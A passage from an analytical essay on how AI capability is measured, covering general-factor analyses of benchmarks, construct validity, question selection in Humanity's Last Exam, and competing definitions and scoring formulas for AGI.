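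The factor also depends on which tests are included. In Krakauer's analysis, the five benchmarks have a total variance of 5, and the first component accounts for 4.5 of it, or 90%. If he added a sixth benchmark uncorrelated with the others, the same component would account for 4.5 out of 6, or 75%.

Similarly, when he added a sixth benchmark, a harder test of general knowledge, the share fell to 62% and the weight on coding dropped from 0.45 to 0.20. But only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks, so the change in models may explain part of the difference.

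Ho and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their scale. If someone split a benchmark into two equally difficult halves, it would count roughly twice as much, even though the questions and the models' answers had not changed.

A test can also fall almost entirely outside the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave up to ten models an image version of Raven's matrices, a classic intelligence test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. The scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. The sample is tiny, but the result raises doubts about whether those benchmarks cover abstract reasoning with images. Ilić and Gignac had no spatial tests, so they call their factor "artificial general ability" and avoid the word "intelligence".

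Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, explains why adding more questions cannot fully solve the problem. One way to justify a test is to show that its questions represent every aspect of an ability. No set of questions can be shown to do this for intelligence, because people can use it in endlessly many situations. Another way is to define the ability first and then show that it causes the scores. The general factors found in language models do not yet meet either standard.

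The general factor also depends on which models are tested. IQ test designers don't create the population they test, whereas AI companies decide which models exist. Companies train these models on overlapping data and often try to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks. If they released many specialised models, the general factor could weaken even if the existing models stayed the same.

Adding DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, to Krakauer's analysis rotated the first component by 6.4 degrees, which hardly changed its weights on the five benchmarks. The old and new directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical. Krakauer considers the rotation his most consequential result, but the model had less influence than he suggests.

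The evidence for several factors is mixed. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham that found two main components in nearly the same data. One was general capability, and he called the other "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics that is common in Anthropic's Claude models. But Krakauer found no second component that passed his significance test.

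Krakauer also argues that models trade some abilities off against others, because seven of the ten correlations became negative after he removed the first component. This is weak evidence because the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights, so removing the component leaves five remainders that add up to about zero for each model. If their variances are equal, such remainders must have an average correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. Particular pairs may still be informative, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science, which remained positively correlated.

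### General ability as an index

A defender of *g* can accept all of this and make the more modest claim that *g* is an index, a view Krakauer quotes. An index summarises a system without causing anything in it. A consumer price index, for example, is useful for comparing one year with another, though it doesn't cause the price of bread to rise. If a general factor stays stable and predicts performance on new tasks, researchers can use it without knowing what produces it.

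Such an index would weaken one part of the 2023 paper. If five benchmarks correlate so strongly that the first component accounts for 90% of the variance, each correlates at about 0.95 with that component. Most reasonable weightings would then give similar rankings. People with very different values could agree that GPT-5, which scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, is more capable than GPT-4, which scores 1.60.

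They would have more trouble with the leading models, where small differences in weighting can change the order. The top ten in that study were within about 0.2 units of each other, less than half a typical year's progress. Ho and colleagues themselves suggest that users give more weight to benchmarks relevant to the applications they prefer.

Letting the correlations set the weights doesn't solve this, because a test then gets more weight if it correlates more strongly with the other tests, whether or not it measures something important. In Krakauer's analysis of six benchmarks, coding had less than half the weight of competition mathematics or graduate-level science. A software company would have good reason to reject that weighting, and the correlations don't show that it would be wrong to do so.

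Even if the factor were stable, someone would still have to choose the tests, just as someone has to choose which goods to include in a price index. The factor might also be partly a result of path dependence. If Krakauer is right that it was strongest when companies all followed the same approach, its strength partly reflects their decisions about what to build. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li could therefore accept that *g* is real, stable and useful for prediction, and still ask whether a benchmark should reward it.

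## What the dispute means for capability scores and claims of AGI

People draw different conclusions from benchmark scores, from the modest claim that a model will label new photographs about as accurately as those in the test to the bold claim that it is close to human intelligence. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, argue that every such conclusion depends on assumptions as well as the score, and that those assumptions need their own evidence. They cite Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li for the analogy between benchmarks and psychological tests, but focus mainly on how scores can support scientific claims.

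A model's error rate on a test is a good estimate of its error rate on new examples if the developers did not train it on the test data, the test examples are independent random draws from the population of interest, and there are enough of them. A claim about image recognition in general also needs evidence that the results carry over to other collections of photographs, and an argument that the benchmark's categories represent image recognition well. The dispute about values is mostly about such arguments.

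### How well benchmarks measure what they name

Benchmark designers often leave these arguments out. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) narrowed about 46,000 papers from leading conferences to 445 that introduced language model benchmarks. A team of 29 experts then recorded how each paper defined the ability it tested, chose its tasks and scored the answers.

About 78% of the papers defined the ability, but 48% of those definitions were contested because the ability, such as "harmlessness", had many possible definitions or no clear one. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are somewhat uncertain because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

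Many of the problems have nothing to do with ethics. For example, some benchmarks reuse questions from mathematics exams that students take without a calculator. These questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how a model will do with larger numbers. Better sampling would fix this regardless of what the designers value.

Contested definitions are harder to fix, because better sampling would not show which definition of harmlessness designers ought to adopt. Bean and colleagues recommend that designers state their definition, say what it leaves out and score its parts separately. This would make their choice of definition visible, which is part of what Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li asked for.

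### Tests written for people

Some of the best-known claims about language models are based on exams and psychological tests written for people. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) pointed out that developers can game such tests by working out the general form of the problems and writing the solution into a program. This happened in the 1960s with a program called ANALOGY.

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) make the more basic objection that a model's score on an intelligence or personality test may not measure the trait that the test measures in people. In the same way, a heart rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. They first published this objection in July 2025.

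Psychologists have a condition for deciding whether a test carries over from one group to another, called measurement invariance. It requires that members of different groups who have the same level of a trait also have the same distribution of answers. In a simple version, the answer to question *i* is

*X*ᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ,

where ξ is the trait, λᵢ is how strongly the question reflects it, αᵢ is a baseline and εᵢ is noise. If λᵢ is 0.8 for people but 0 for language models, a model's answer contains no information about the trait, even though the test still produces a score.

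Personality tests show how this can mislead. Many ask people to rate statements from 1 to 5 and reverse the scoring of some, so that a 4 counts as a 2. If half the statements are reversed, a model that answers 4 every time gets an average of 3. In one human sample, the averages for the five main traits were between 2.89 and 3.66, so the model's scores would look like an ordinary person's.

The objection is weaker for exams, because a correct answer to a law question is correct whatever process the model used. But the inference from passing the exam to being able to do a lawyer's job may not hold for models. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom an American judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had invented. The example shows why the inference is risky, but it doesn't show that exam scores led the lawyers to trust the system.

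Sühr and colleagues also discuss the opposing view of Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who argues that benchmarks have driven progress by ranking models reliably. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set from new photographs, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues accept this use of benchmarks, but they say rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, and they warn against treating a ranking as a measurement of intelligence. MMLU, a popular test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A simple average over questions therefore gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry, though nobody has shown that law questions are a better sign of general intelligence.

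### Humanity's Last Exam

The way designers select questions can also change what a score means. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of expert-level questions from many disciplines. Phan and colleagues, who introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), tested candidate questions on leading models and removed those the models could answer. The best score on the full set was then 8%.

To see the effect of this selection, suppose experts write 1,000 questions and a model can answer 600 of them. If the designers remove those 600, the model scores 0% on the remaining 400. A later model that can answer 900 of the original questions, including the same 600, scores 300 out of 400, or 75%. Scores on the published exam therefore rise from 0% to 75%, while scores on the full set of original questions would rise from 60% to 90%.

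In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. Selection helps explain why the first scores were so low, but it cannot explain most of the 66-point rise on the same exam. Models became much better at answering difficult academic questions, whatever one thinks of the choice of subjects. The two figures do not show how much of the improvement came from tools, which the models tested in early 2025 did not have.

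The rise also does not show how close the model is to general intelligence. If the designers had kept more of the easy questions, the same model would have scored higher. And because every question has a known answer, the exam does not test whether a model can choose a promising research problem. The best evidence on that is the research models have done.

### Values in definitions of AGI

In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart extend the 2023 argument from benchmarks to definitions of AGI. They think such definitions depend on values because intelligence is a thick concept and because deciding which technologies are worth building is itself an ethical and political question.

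OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition gives little weight to unpaid work, such as looking after a sick parent. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Michael Bhaskar proposed a test in which a machine has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months.

Definitions also differ on whether a machine must be able to act in the physical world. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework from Google DeepMind, leaves out physical tasks. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should be able to enter an unfamiliar American home and make coffee. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that physical tasks are no harder to specify than mental ones, so ease of measurement does not seem to explain why the framework omits them.

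Most definitions require generality, though the philosopher Nick Bostrom does not think a machine needs generality to match or surpass human performance. Most also treat intelligence as a property of a single person or machine, but Bostrom and others have described firms, research communities and societies as intelligent. If developers took groups as their model, they might test how well AI systems work with people and with each other, and so build different systems.

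The disagreement alone does not prove that values explain each choice, since some of it may reflect different guesses about which research will succeed. But evidence could not settle whether unpaid care should count as much as paid work, so the argument is strong for at least some choices.

One response is to treat a definition only as a shared vocabulary. *Levels of AGI* begins this way, offering one for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that the best definition for one of these purposes may not be the best for another. For example, a regulator worried about cyberattacks and a company tracking its products' progress could reasonably want different tests.

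*Unsocial Intelligence* also changes the authors' recommendation. In 2023, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li asked researchers to state and defend their values. In 2024, they and Smart said that openness is probably not enough, because most people affected by AI lack the expertise to use a technical disclosure to propose an alternative. They wanted those people to help define the goals of AI, and mentioned citizens' assemblies as one way for the public to influence such decisions. They did not say what definition this process might produce.

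### Giving up AGI as a goal

A year later, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li, Smart and 13 others went further. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- People use the same word and wrongly assume that they agree on the goal.
- Vague concepts lead to experiments that cannot refute anything.
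- Researchers present ethical and political questions as purely technical.
- Money, prestige or luck determines which goals the field adopts.
- Developers appeal to generality to put off deciding what a system is for.
- Affected communities and other disciplines have little say.

The term AGI can hide disagreement about what it means. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but according to press reports from December 2024, its agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other.

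Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend more specific goals, a wider variety of goals and methods, and more participation in choosing them. They also consider the view that AGI is a good goal and only needs a better definition. They concede that *Levels of AGI* avoids some of the traps by separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks. They also concede that they cannot rule out further improvements.

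They still prefer to drop AGI as a goal, partly because its supporters usually want a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with pursuing many specific goals. They also think the term is so tied up with hype that careful definitions will not help much, and that benefiting people would be a better overall aim. These are reasonable arguments against organising a field around AGI, but much weaker arguments against measuring how close a system is to a clearly stated standard.

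### A score for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a standard. It counts an AI system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that builds on Carroll's three levels and is based on more than a century of factor analysis. It takes ten broad domains from the theory and gives each 10 points.

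| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These results are for two older models, not the systems of late 2026. They still show how much an overall score depends on how the points are combined.

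Adding the points lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, does not allow this. GPT-5 scores 0 on long-term memory storage, so its geometric mean is 0%. Without that domain, its ordinary average would be 63% and its geometric mean 58%, so the zero accounts for almost all of the difference between the two averages.

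Neither result is a mistake. The ordinary average may be a fair summary if a user can supply the missing memory by pasting in old notes. For an assistant that must learn a new job over several months, the zero could matter more than all the other scores. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable and that a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

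Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing one average by combining many. For domain scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, his starting point is the generalised mean

AGIₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and lower values penalise weak domains even more. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%. (He used an earlier version of the scores, in which GPT-5's total was 58%.)

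This penalises uneven abilities, but it adds new choices. If Fourati had averaged only from 0 to 1, GPT-5 would have scored about 46%. He also replaces zeros with a tiny positive number so that the formula works, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. With a minimum of 1%, it would have been 39%.

Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because GPT-5 scored only about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. But there is no reason percentages on different scales should match, and other benchmarks would have supported the higher figure.

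### Can a human theory fit a machine?

The evidence for each domain in *A Definition of AGI* comes from people. If Sühr and colleagues are right, researchers need to check whether the same structure holds in AI systems before they interpret AI scores as they would human scores. People who are excellent at mathematics can usually also form new memories, but GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. An average that predicts a person's performance may therefore predict a model's much less well.

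Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, is more sympathetic to starting with the human theory. A nomological network is a set of expected relations between an ability, other abilities and performance on tasks. For example, reasoning should be related to working memory and should help with logic puzzles and planning. Freiesleben thinks researchers should specify such a network before they build a test. Starting with the human network keeps words like "reasoning" close to what users understand by them, and researchers can revise the network if models turn out to differ from humans.

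The two positions are compatible if Hendrycks and colleagues' domains are a hypothesis about AI systems, which researchers can test by giving many models many tasks. Such tests could show that two domains should be merged or that one should be split, but not that each domain deserves 10% of the total.

### Ranking intelligence on one line

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that any set of weights could be the right one. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Since there are countless possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to sort and weigh them, they conclude that any single scale is arbitrary. For every formula that gives a system a precise level of intelligence, another, about equally plausible, will give a very different result.

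They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. A bizarre mistake therefore does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not show that people lack it. A system with a high IQ score may also lack the other abilities that usually accompany such a score in people.

This is a good argument against a precise universal scale, but it doesn't rule out every comparison. GPT-5 has at least as many points as GPT-4 in each of the ten domains, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. To rank GPT-4 higher, people would have to add a domain in which it did better.

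The weights also make no difference at the top of Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, because a system with full marks in every domain scores 100% under an ordinary average, a geometric mean or Fourati's measure. People could still dispute the choice of domains and what counts as full marks. The weights mainly affect claims about how far away AGI is, such as the claim that GPT-5 was more than halfway there.

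### What evidence can settle

The central question is whether evidence can justify the choice of domains, weights and thresholds, or whether people first have to agree on what the score is for. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) try to avoid this question by replacing intelligence with generality. One of their definitions of generality is a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks. They think this requires only a diverse and representative sample of tasks, with no assumption about a hidden trait called intelligence.

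Dhar and colleagues avoid the question of what intelligence is, but someone still has to choose which distribution of tasks the sample should represent. A distribution based on office work will give a lot of weight to coding and email, while one based on everything people do in a day will give more weight to cooking and childcare.

Once people have agreed on the purpose of a capability score, they can largely rely on evidence to decide how to weight the tests in it. Suppose a hospital wants to know which model will make the fewest serious errors in discharge letters. It can try several models, count the errors, find out which test scores predict them best, and set the weights accordingly. But the hospital would first have to decide which errors count as serious.

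The purpose of an evaluation can greatly change GPT-5's average, even when the test results are the same. Someone who needs help with written work might count only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, where GPT-5 averages 90%. Chollet argues that tests of general ability should leave out accumulated knowledge and skills and focus on learning new ones. Without knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, GPT-5 averages 40% on the remaining abilities.

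Thresholds for AGI raise the same issue. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examines the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he finds that the claim holds under definitions based on task performance but fails under those based on human ability profiles or on learning new skills. Definitions based on economic value give no clear answer without data on how many workers AI has replaced. The scoring is his own, but it shows how two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

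That matters when a contract or law depends on the answer. The parties to a contract can choose a threshold that suits them, such as an amount of profit. A government writing rules for everyone has more reason to explain its choice and let others challenge it. This supports Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li's call for open debate about values.

A measured capability is just as real however much people think it should count towards general intelligence. If a model can break into a hospital's computer network, its attacks are just as harmful when a zero for long-term memory lowers its AGI score. Hendrycks and colleagues define AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen or run a sophisticated cyber campaign separately from AGI, and note that such systems could arrive first. Values still help determine which of these dangers people test for and how much evidence they want before restricting a model.
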